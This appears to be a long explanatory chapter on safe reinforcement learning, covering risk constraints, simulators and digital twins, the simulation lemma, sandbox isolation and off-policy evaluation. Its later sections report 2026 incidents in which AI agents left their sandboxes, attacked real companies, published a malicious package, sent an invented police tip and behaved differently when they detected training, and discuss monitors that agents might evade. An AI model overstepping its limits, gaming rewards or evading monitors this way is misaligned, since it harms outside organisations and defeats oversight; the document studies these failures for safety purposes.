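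A good prior policy also helps an agent learn. In one simulated task, the researchers halved the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15, which made the goal harder to find. Agents that started from scratch had not learned the task after 200 episodes, even with protection. An agent that began with the prior policy's skills but used a simple "brake" rule as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. SOOPER also tolerated random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum action, although its prior policy was trained without them. This worked only because the prior policy was cautious enough, which the algorithm cannot verify.

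### When the average hides a disaster

Suppose a company limits an agent to an average of one minute of downtime a day. An agent that causes a one-minute outage every day meets that limit exactly, and so does one that causes a 24-hour outage every 1,440 days, or about every four years. A constrained Markov decision process treats the two as equally safe.

SOOPER's guarantee has this weakness too, because it limits only the expected cost. The probability of 1 − δ accounts for the chance that the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong, and isn't the probability that a given episode stays within budget. The researchers checked the guarantee by averaging over 128 simulated episodes at a time, which could hide a few very bad ones.

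Engineers can limit the probability of a bad outcome instead. Ray and colleagues mention constraints of the form

P(total cost ≥ C) ≤ p

If C is an hour of downtime in a day and p is 1%, however, the agent with the 24-hour outage still passes, because its outage happens on only 0.07% of days. This kind of limit also doesn't account for how far a bad day exceeds C. Another option is to limit conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst outcomes. On the worst 1% of days, the same agent averages 100 minutes of downtime, so a limit of 10 minutes would exclude it.

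Both require evidence about rare events, which is slow to collect. Only 10 of every 1,000 episodes are in the worst 1%. By the rule of three, it would take 4,320 days without a day-long outage, or nearly 12 years, to show with 95% confidence that such outages happen less than once in 1,440 days.

Setting the limit to zero avoids the averaging problem in principle. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means every possible episode has zero cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) takes this approach and compares it with ten existing methods, also run with a limit of zero. The Lagrangian method is poorly suited to this setting because, with d at zero, the measured cost is never below the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. One accident early in training makes the agent permanently more cautious, and it may avoid cost by doing nothing.

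A limit can also apply in each state separately, as in Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, so low risk at night can't offset high risk at noon. But if the limit covers only the average over the agent's possible actions in a state, it can still allow a small chance of a terrible action. A stricter version requires the agent to stay out of unsafe states with high probability. Wendl and colleagues list this as an unsolved extension of their work. They note that an earlier method, MASE, enforces such a limit, but it relies on an emergency stop that can in effect halt time in any state. A load balancer has no such stop, because users keep sending requests.

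## Practising on a copy: simulators and staging environments

Engineers can stop a simulator at any point, rewind it and run the same minute a thousand times. How much an agent's practice in the simulator helps it on the live system depends on the simulation gap, the difference between how the two systems behave.

### What each kind of copy leaves out

Engineers use four main kinds of copy, and each leaves out something different:

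| Copy | What it consists of | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Equations for queues, heat flow or motion | Anything nobody wrote an equation for, such as a payroll program on the same servers |
| Digital twin | A simulator of one particular installation, fitted to measurements | Conditions in which nobody took measurements |
| Replay | Recorded traffic, sent to the agent at the original times | Users' reactions to what the agent does |
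| Staging environment | The real software on separate machines | Real users, full load and often real data |

Replay uses requests from real users, but those requests don't change in response to the agent. If the agent slows replies from 50 milliseconds to ten seconds, real users will reload the page and add to the load, while the recorded requests will arrive as before. Programs that imitate users can react, though not always accurately. In *UserArena* (2026), when one language model played the shoppers, a change had more than twice the effect it had in a production test.

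Simulators also tend to simplify timing. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026) looks at software that assigns factory jobs to machines. On a real factory floor, measurements arrive at different times, so the situation may have changed by the time the agent decides, and the machine it chooses may no longer be able to take the job. When a job finishes late, it is hard to tell whether the agent chose badly or something unrelated broke down.

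### From the model to the house and back

The usual procedure is to build the copy, calibrate it against measurements, train the agent on it, test the agent under conditions it hasn't practised in, move the agent to the live system, and correct the copy wherever it differs from that system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through this process in an occupied house in Madrid with 13 separately heated zones.

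Their digital twin reproduced the building's shape, materials, heating pipes and occupancy schedules. Every half hour, the agent chose the water temperature and which floor valves to open. The researchers trained several agents for 200 episodes each and picked the best one. In a simulated winter, it kept nearly all the rooms comfortable, though the temperature in one bedroom fell up to 2°C below its limit. In an earlier study on a simpler simulated house, they also tested agents on a building with worse insulation, and the agents kept the rooms comfortable by using more energy.

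The real house differed from the twin in ways that training could not have revealed. Two of the measurements the agent relied on were not available there, so the researchers had to retrain it without them. Outdoor humidity and sunlight didn't match the weather file, so they adjusted the simulated weather. Indoor humidity still jumped unexpectedly because people took showers and left the bathroom door open. The researchers added bursts of moisture to the model and let them spread to neighbouring rooms.

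Other differences were harder to model. The valve switches sat in a metal box that weakened the Wi-Fi signal, and a lost connection could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next decision. The occupants sometimes changed the settings again when the floor didn't warm up at once. Sunlight through a large glass wall heated the living room even with the valves shut.

The agent never learned by trial in the house itself, because every correction went through the twin. Over 13 days in March and April 2026, it mostly kept the rooms within their limits, and Manjavacas and colleagues attribute much of the overheating to the sun. They had no ordinary controller in the house to compare it with, and mild spring weather is a poor test of how it would perform in winter.

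Some of these surprises can appear before the agent controls anything. *LC-Opt* proposes a trial on a small physical cooling rig, followed by a "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where the agent reads live sensors and software records its decisions without carrying them out. Shadow mode would reveal a missing sensor immediately, but it might not reveal a slow valve, because the agent's commands never reach the valve.

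### How small errors grow

A simulator with small errors everywhere may still be useful, or it may be badly misleading. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's expected return in the simulator can differ from its expected return on the live system.

Let ε_R be the largest error in the simulator's rewards. Let ε_P be the largest error in its transition probabilities for any state and action, adding up the differences over all possible next states. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the two returns differ by at most

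ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_P × R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

Suppose the simulator gives a server a 1% chance of crashing at each step, and the true chance is 1.5%. The simulator's probabilities for "crash" and "no crash" are each off by 0.005, so ε_P is 0.01. With exact rewards, R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 49.5. The highest possible return is 100, so an error of half a percentage point in the crash probability could make the simulator's estimate of the return wrong by almost half the maximum.

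At each step, the simulator puts 0.005 of the probability on the wrong next state. An agent in the wrong state can lose up to the entire future return, which is 100, so with a discount factor of 0.99, one step's error reduces the return by at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495. The same error can happen at every step, and the discount weights add up to 100, so the total loss is at most 49.5.

This is a worst case, and the lemma even overstates the worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it goes on adding misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds all the probability there is. With ε_P at 0.03, it gives a bound of 148.5, which is more than the highest possible return. They instead track how much probability the two systems still have in common, which is at least (1 − ε_P/2)^t after t steps. With R_max =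 1, their bound is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

This comes to 33.1 in the server example, and to 59.8 when ε_P is 0.03.

Nobody can improve on this bound, because Lobel and Parr found two systems whose returns differ by exactly that much. In one, a service earns 1 per step forever. The other is identical except that at each step the service has a 1 in 200 chance of moving to a state that earns 0 forever. If the first is the simulator and the second is the live system, the simulator predicts a return of 100 and the true figure is 66.9. The error comes entirely from the trap that the simulator leaves out. The live service has only a 0.7% chance of still running after 1,000 steps, but discounting gives little weight to the distant future, so even 66.9 makes the system look more reliable than it is.

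Most errors do less damage. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the transition errors over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. A cooling simulator that is wrong only about start-up can therefore be accurate for a policy that never shuts the plant down. But the agent's actions affect which states it visits, and training can lead it to states where the simulator is wrong.

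### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

Training favours policies that earn the most reward in the simulator, whether that reward comes from real skill or from simulator errors. If 100 policies would each earn exactly 50 on the live system, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5, the highest-scoring policy will appear to earn about 62.5, on average. It will still earn 50 on deployment, and comparing more policies widens this gap.

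A simulator error that affects a whole type of action is more dangerous than random noise. If a load-balancing simulator leaves out the server time that duplicate requests use, the agent will learn to send every request to all ten servers, because it then always gets the fastest reply. On the live system, this would turn 900 requests a second into 9,000, and the servers can complete only 1,000.

A simulator's errors can do more harm when an agent uses it to choose the best policy than when it uses it to estimate the value of a single policy. Lobel and Parr note that an agent using the policy that is best in the simulator can lose up to twice the simulator's error compared with the truly best policy.

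*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) shows that a single error can make a simulator useless. In its example, an agent must find the only gate through a row of obstacles, and hitting an obstacle ends the episode. A simulator that omits the gate is wrong about just one action in one state, but the agent still has to try the obstacles one at a time, as it would without a simulator. If the simulator instead shows a gate in the wrong place, the policy that does best in simulation runs into an obstacle in the real environment.

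Jiang proposed a way to repair such a simulator with real data. The agent finds the best policy in the simulator and tries it in the real environment. If the agent receives much less reward than the simulator predicted, it keeps using that policy to collect data. Once it has tried an action often enough in some state, it replaces the simulator's probabilities for that action and state with the observed frequencies, then looks for a new best policy.

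The number of real trials depends on how many of the simulator's entries are wrong, not on the size of the system, as long as the simulator stays optimistic as its errors are repaired. The bound is still very large because it contains a factor of H⁴/ε³, where H is the length of an episode and ε is the acceptable loss. For ten steps and an ε of 0.1, that factor is 10 million. More importantly for a live system, the agent discovers that a gate is false by hitting the obstacle.

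Engineers often can't edit a complicated simulator directly, but they can end a simulated episode whenever the agent reaches a place where they know the simulator is wrong. This stops the agent from exploiting the error, but it can also block a good route. In one of Jiang's examples, the simulator has a gate in the right place but is wrong about what happens after the agent goes through it. Ending the episode there blocks the only way to the reward.

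### Training on many versions at once

If engineers don't know a parameter exactly, they can vary it during training. This is called domain randomisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in mobile networks, writes the aim as

maximise over π: E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here ξ is one set of simulator parameters, p(ξ) is the distribution these sets are drawn from, and J_ξ(π) is the return of policy π in the simulator with parameters ξ. A trick that works only because one parameter value is wrong will fail in most versions of the simulator, so training is less likely to reinforce it.

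This protection can make an agent use more resources than it needs, and it may fail outside the range of conditions used in training. For example, suppose an agent chooses how many units of cooling to supply, with a penalty of 1 per unit and 100 if the equipment overheats. An agent trained only on a heat load of 10 will supply 10 units, and the equipment will overheat if the real load is 11. An agent trained on loads spread evenly from 8 to 12 will supply 12 units. This prevents overheating at a load of 11, but is 20% more cooling than necessary at a load of 10. At a load of 13, which is outside the training range, the equipment still overheats.

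A wider range therefore protects against more errors but makes the policy more wasteful. Engineers can narrow the range by system identification, which means fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements of the real system. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains that one calibration may not last because temperature changes, radiation damage and settling machinery gradually alter a particle accelerator while its simulator stays the same. Fine-tuning the policy on a small amount of real data can close some of the gap, but any experiments this involves take place on the real machine.

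Engineers can randomise failures as well as physical parameters. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a fusion machine while randomly hiding 30% of its magnetic sensors in each episode. The resulting policy could work with different sets of sensors and needed no backup controller for sensor faults. It carried over to a second, independently built simulator and to the real machine, where it made two changes to the plasma's shape.

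### Results on real equipment

Fusion research also provides a closely measured example of transfer from simulator to real machine. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network to control all the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses the coils to hold very hot plasma in place. According to *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks* (2022), Degrave's team trained the network to cope with parameters whose real values they couldn't know in advance. The network also had to produce each action within 50 microseconds.

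A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), measured how well such policies worked on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The machine's standard controller formed the plasma. After 0.45 seconds, the learned policy took over and tried to hold the plasma's shape and current for one second. The researchers measured the shape error every tenth of a millisecond. The error was 1.209 in a run from the earlier work and 0.698 in an updated run. A policy with a reward designed to improve accuracy had an error of 0.863.

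The paper concludes that reducing the error in simulation further would bring little benefit for this task. The remaining gap may be because the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. The effects of that difference built up over the second, much as errors compound in the simulation lemma. But each figure comes from a single run, so the ranking of the policies is uncertain.

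A tokamak run is over in seconds, while a heating network has to supply a factory continuously. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analysed an agent that ran the heating network of a research factory, with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Engineers had calibrated the simulator on real data. Over a two-day check, its total electricity was within 6% of the measured figure and its total gas within 5%. They then compared the agent with the existing rule-based controller:

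| Measure | Simulator: rules | Simulator: agent | Real network: rules | Real network: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The agent beat the rules on all of these measures in the simulator, but only on emissions on the real network, where its total penalty was about three times that of the rules. It ran stably, though, with the old controller ready to take over if the temperature left its permitted range.

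The calibration may have checked the wrong quantity, total energy use over two days. Two simulators can match on that total and still deliver the heat at different times, and the agent failed most at keeping the water hot enough. Several calibrated parameters also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of errors in the model or the measurements. The comparison on the real system lasted only three days, against 90 in the simulator, and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

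A simple simulator is sometimes enough. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes a study in which Silvestri and colleagues trained an agent on a much simplified thermal model of a building, calibrated on measured data. In simulation, the agent used 29% more energy than an ideal controller that plans ahead with a model. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The agent would have looked unpromising next to the ideal controller, but the building's operator cared about whether it beat the rule-based one.

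### Training a coding agent where it will work

For a language-model agent that writes software, a copy can be much closer to the original, because most of what the agent acts on is itself software. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes training a coding agent with tools that match those in the company's product. Each task runs in its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which can hold a complete development environment, including a browser. Some tools, such as code search, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company runs a separate copy of them for training.

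These machines make it easy to explore. Cursor can save a machine's files and memory in the middle of a task and start more copies from that point. If the agent runs a command that wrecks the project, the damage stays in one disposable machine, as long as the command can't affect anything outside it.

In the talk *Building Cursor Composer* (AI Engineer, 2025), Cursor's Lee Robinson explained the value of training the first version of the agent with the product's real tools. During training, the agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and software compares the results. Practising with the product's own search tool lets the agent learn when a search is worth making. The agent did 23.5% better on questions about a codebase with that tool than without it. This shows that the tool is useful, but not how much worse the agent would have done after practising with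 an imitation.

A simulator needs realistic tasks as well as a faithful copy of the computer. Cursor built a test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' coding sessions. A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and comes with a much shorter description. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on it, up from 44.2% for its predecessor. Composer 2 also had more training of other kinds, so we can't attribute the gain to the realistic environment.

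Cursor deliberately makes its training environment differ from the product in some ways. It can check the details of tool calls more strictly, which encourages the agent to be precise, and it can remove some tools. Practising on a copy also let the company catch bad habits before release. At different points, the agent began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor says it occasionally adds rewards to correct such behaviour.

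### When the agent can tell it is practising

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake or real, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. In a fake environment, he said, it may try tricks that it has learned will earn a better reward. This is an interview remark rather than a measurement, so we can't tell from it how often this happens or how much harm it does.

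An agent can behave differently in practice and in deployment without being aware of which it is in, because a policy can respond differently to any two situations that look different. If every practice machine has the same user name, or all its files were created in the same minute, training can link a trick to that detail. The agent will then use the trick where the detail is present and may behave quite differently on a customer's computer.

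For safety testing, the worst case is an agent that behaves well only when it detects that it is running in a copy. It could avoid deleting files in 30,000 practice sessions and still delete them in production, because every session contained a clue that real users' machines lack. More sessions containing the same clue wouldn't expose the problem.

Engineers can try to remove the clues. Cursor routes its practice machines' internet traffic through a filter, which it designed to work without the special settings programs normally need, so that the machines look more like real ones. But the filter adds a security certificate to each machine, and a model could learn to recognise the certificate. Removing known clues makes practice machines harder to recognise, but it doesn't show that a model can't recognise them.

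### What a clean run can certify

By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated runs without a failure are good evidence that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs in the simulator. That result applies to the live system only if the simulator includes the relevant hazard, gives it a realistic probability, and tests the agent under conditions like those in deployment.

Simulators and staging environments can be very useful for testing an agent against hazards that engineers know about. Engineers can crash two servers at once, cut off a sensor, or double the traffic in seconds, and see whether the agent keeps the service running. They can repeat the test as often as they like, including under conditions too dangerous to create on the live system. When the agent fails, they learn what to fix. A long series of successes is good evidence that the agent can handle that hazard, as long as they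 repeat the tests when the system changes.

Running a simulator more times provides no evidence about a hazard it doesn't include. Manjavacas and colleagues could have simulated a thousand winters without learning that someone would shower with the bathroom door open. They could use their digital twin to test the agent against this behaviour only after they had seen it happen in the house and added it to the model.

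The method in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) trains new policies in a simulator. Before a policy goes live, the final safety check uses data that an existing safe policy has collected in production. The resulting guarantee is meant to hold with high probability, however inaccurate the simulator is.

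## Keeping practice environments apart from live systems

A practice environment makes an agent's mistakes harmless only if nothing the agent does there reaches the outside world, however closely the environment resembles the live system. Suppose a company has an agent practise handling refunds in a staging environment. Engineers build it by copying the live software, the customer database and the settings, including the password for the email service. When the agent works through 1,000 invented refunds, 1,000 real customers get emails about refunds they won't receive.

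### What separation requires

The most important step is to leave the agent no route to outside networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, included rules in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) for organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability. Under these rules, a test should by default run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The access keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers should check the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

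Credentials and data inside the environment should be useless anywhere else. With a dummy password, the refund agent could not have sent its emails even over an open network, and with invented customers, it would have had no real people to email. If the agent needs software packages, web pages or other outside resources, engineers can store copies in the environment.

Engineers also need a reliable way to stop a run, and the agent needs a way to end its own task if it finds something wrong.

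Agents may also need to be kept apart from each other. Models in training at OpenAI exchanged notes between separate runs and used them to improve their answers, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. OpenAI warned that this can undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent. The rule of three also depends on independence.

Any of these measures can fail, so engineers combine them. If a network filter fails in one run in 1,000 and a monitor independently misses one escape in 1,000, an escape gets past both in one run in a million. Even that rate matters for a large AI company. Anthropic had about 481 million transcripts to scan when it searched its records for escapes. Before July 2026, it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

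### What the agents reached in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed serious failures to keep practice environments apart from live systems in 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents, published in September, on Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and on Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. The first five rows describe evaluations, in which engineers measure what a model can do without changing its weights.

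| Agent | Stage | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (January) | Evaluation | Outside organisations' systems, after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evaluation | A real company with a name like its fictional target's; it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Anthropic research model | Evaluation | Accounts at unrelated organisations |
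| Claude Mythos 5 | Evaluation | PyPI, a public store of Python software; 15 systems that installed its malicious package; a security company's database |
| OpenAI models (July) | Evaluation | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services |
| OpenAI research model (20 September) | Training | A public chatbot |

The agents got out through configuration errors and software flaws. In the July case, OpenAI had switched off the models' usual guardrails because it intended them to stay in the sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Safety therefore depended much more on the sandbox, which failed to contain them.

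Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers, in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

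An escape during training can also make the agent more likely to look for a way out next time. If the agent gets the right answer from an outside chatbot and the grader checks only the answer, training rewards the escape along with the answer.

Anthropic tested something close to this by deliberately training a model on 80 practice environments in which an agent could earn rewards by cheating. In later tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to other organisations. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. A language model imitated the tools' responses, so these tests don't show how often the trained model would do this on real systems.

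### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

An agent that recognises a practice environment may behave well only there. Anthropic's four evaluation incidents involved a different confusion, because the agents were on the live internet but had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same partner. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

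Because of the false statement, any sign of the real internet could also have been part of a very realistic exercise. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it eventually worked out that the systems were real, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

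Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible and reran it. The model then became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the exercise covered it.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, but a better-behaved model would have stopped when it found they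 were online.

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing its transcripts. It resumed them after adding software that watches for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, most training had resumed, though some environments remained off.

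Testers must now state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, which would make the description false.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The test therefore doesn't measure how often they would do the same on the live internet.

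One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's explanations, which wrongly described the systems as simulated. A check on network traffic doesn't depend on those explanations.

### When the practice copy breaks

On 9 October, Anthropic reported a set of less severe cases on live websites. In one, an unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

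The engineers had supplied a harmless substitute for the real form, but the agent could still reach the real one. If the agent had been unable to access the real site, the same fault would have caused the task to fail. Anthropic's rules also require testers to confirm that a task can be completed, because an agent that can't finish it as intended will often look for another way.

Missing parts of an environment contributed to other incidents. Mediafax reports that agents working together on a spreadsheet at OpenAI couldn't open each other's files because of a faulty setup, so they put the spreadsheet on a public service. OpenAI repaired the setup and later switched off live internet access during training.

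In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to their crime centre. Haiku sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

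Anthropic considers the real-world effects of these cases minimal. For the tip, that was partly because the police had a working spam filter, which Anthropic could not have counted on.

After Claude bypassed safeguards, Anthropic extended its restrictions on live internet access to all internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Two weeks later, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* mentioned the restrictions and gave no indication that Anthropic had lifted them.

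### The training run of 20 September

By 20 September, OpenAI had stopped giving its most capable models live internet access during training. The models instead used an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The 20 September incident was therefore a failure of this offline setup.

The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The search tool in its environment returned nothing useful, and the agent found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this in less than 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it soon after. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and OpenAI cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

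In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If the September alert was of that kind, the run continued for about two hours too long. Asking a chatbot some questions did little harm, but a more destructive agent would have had the same two and a half hours, enough for 900 actions at one every ten seconds.

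OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It added blocks in two independent layers, reviewed its monitoring and automatic stops, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It does not plan to resume training the model involved.

### Stored pages instead of the live internet

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would continue to train frontier models without access to the live internet. Agents still have browsers, tools for operating a computer and places to run code, but these work only with stored material. Agents can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. The policy will last until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI didn't specify those safeguards. The policy was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI published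 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The isolation is incomplete because OpenAI keeps some outside connections for measurements, logs and identity checks. During the September pause, it set teams of its own agents to look for ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI said the agents found no route they could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. Its safety case therefore depends on the monitors, and on a stop that works once they raise an alarm.

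Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

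### What isolation costs

Critics had often asked OpenAI why it didn't simply disconnect its models. An anonymous security engineer at the company replied in September that training draws on many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable problem.

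Adler doubted that full physical separation would be worth the trouble for a company acting alone. He argued that it would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο*, 2026). OpenAI chose a less strict separation that keeps some connections. This avoids much of that burden, but the company has to keep defending those connections.

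Separating practice environments from live systems is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, so a company running agents on 1,000 processors would need roughly 200 more to monitor them.

Stored content also widens the simulation gap. Suppose 3% of the pages an agent uses change in some important way each month. For a task that relies on five pages, the chance that all five still match the live web after six months is 40% (0.97^30). The agent can still practice, because a grader can take the correct answer from the same stored pages, but it is learning to use sites that have since changed.

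A form's interactions are harder to store than the form itself, because engineers have to record or imitate what happens after the agent presses each button. In another of the cases Anthropic reported in October, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An agent can learn where the last step is by completing similar forms, but offline it can practise only on forms whose later pages someone has built.

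A practice environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and invented data. OpenAI also found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so models don't always look safer in practice environments than in production.

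OpenAI maintains that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet. Comparing agents trained with and without live access would show how much skill they lose without it. For now, an agent may have to learn some things about live websites after OpenAI's employees start using it for practical work, when its mistakes can again affect real sites.

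## Learning from recorded data instead of new trials

A running system can record every decision its controller makes. Engineers can use these records to train a new policy or to estimate how one would perform before it controls anything (off-policy evaluation). Neither use puts the live system at risk, but each record contains only the result of the action the old policy took, not the results other actions would have had.

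### Reweighting old decisions

Suppose that when a server stops responding, a policy either restarts it or waits for it to recover. The reward is 1 if the server is working again within ten minutes and 0 if not. The old policy decides partly by chance and restarts 2% of these servers, while a new policy would restart 50%. The average of the recorded rewards measures only the old policy, so engineers weight each record before averaging:

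estimate = average of r × π(a|x) / μ(a|x)

Here x is the situation, a is the action taken and r is the reward. μ(a|x) is the probability that the old policy, also called the logging policy, would choose that action in that situation, and π(a|x) is the same probability for the new policy. A record of a restart gets a weight of 0.50/0.02 = 25, and a record of waiting gets 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51. The weights make up for how rarely the old policy restarted anything, so the estimate is correct on average. With 1,000 records, the result might be:

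| Action | Records | Servers that recovered | Weight | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 20 | 16 | 25 | 0.40 |
| Wait | 980 | 588 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The estimate for the new policy is 0.70, compared with 0.604 for the old one. But more than half of the new policy's estimate comes from 20 records of restarts, 16 of which worked. If only 12 had worked, the estimate would be 0.60 and the new policy would look no better than the old one.

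More records make the estimate steadier. Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues (2017), in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, tested the method on a similar decision in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a policy chooses how many minutes to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. With 3,500 records, the median error was 8%. Engineers can also use the same records to compare thousands of candidate policies, because the margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies.

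If the old policy never restarted a server, μ is zero for restarts and there is no valid estimate. A program that applies the formula anyway to 1,000 records of waiting, 600 of them successful, would print 0.30, as if every restart had failed. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that when returns can't be negative, missing actions can only make the new policy look worse on average. If the reward is minus the waiting time, as it was for the load balancer, missing actions make the new policy look better, because missing records count as no waiting and an untried action looks perfect. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by rescaling all returns to lie between 0 and 1.

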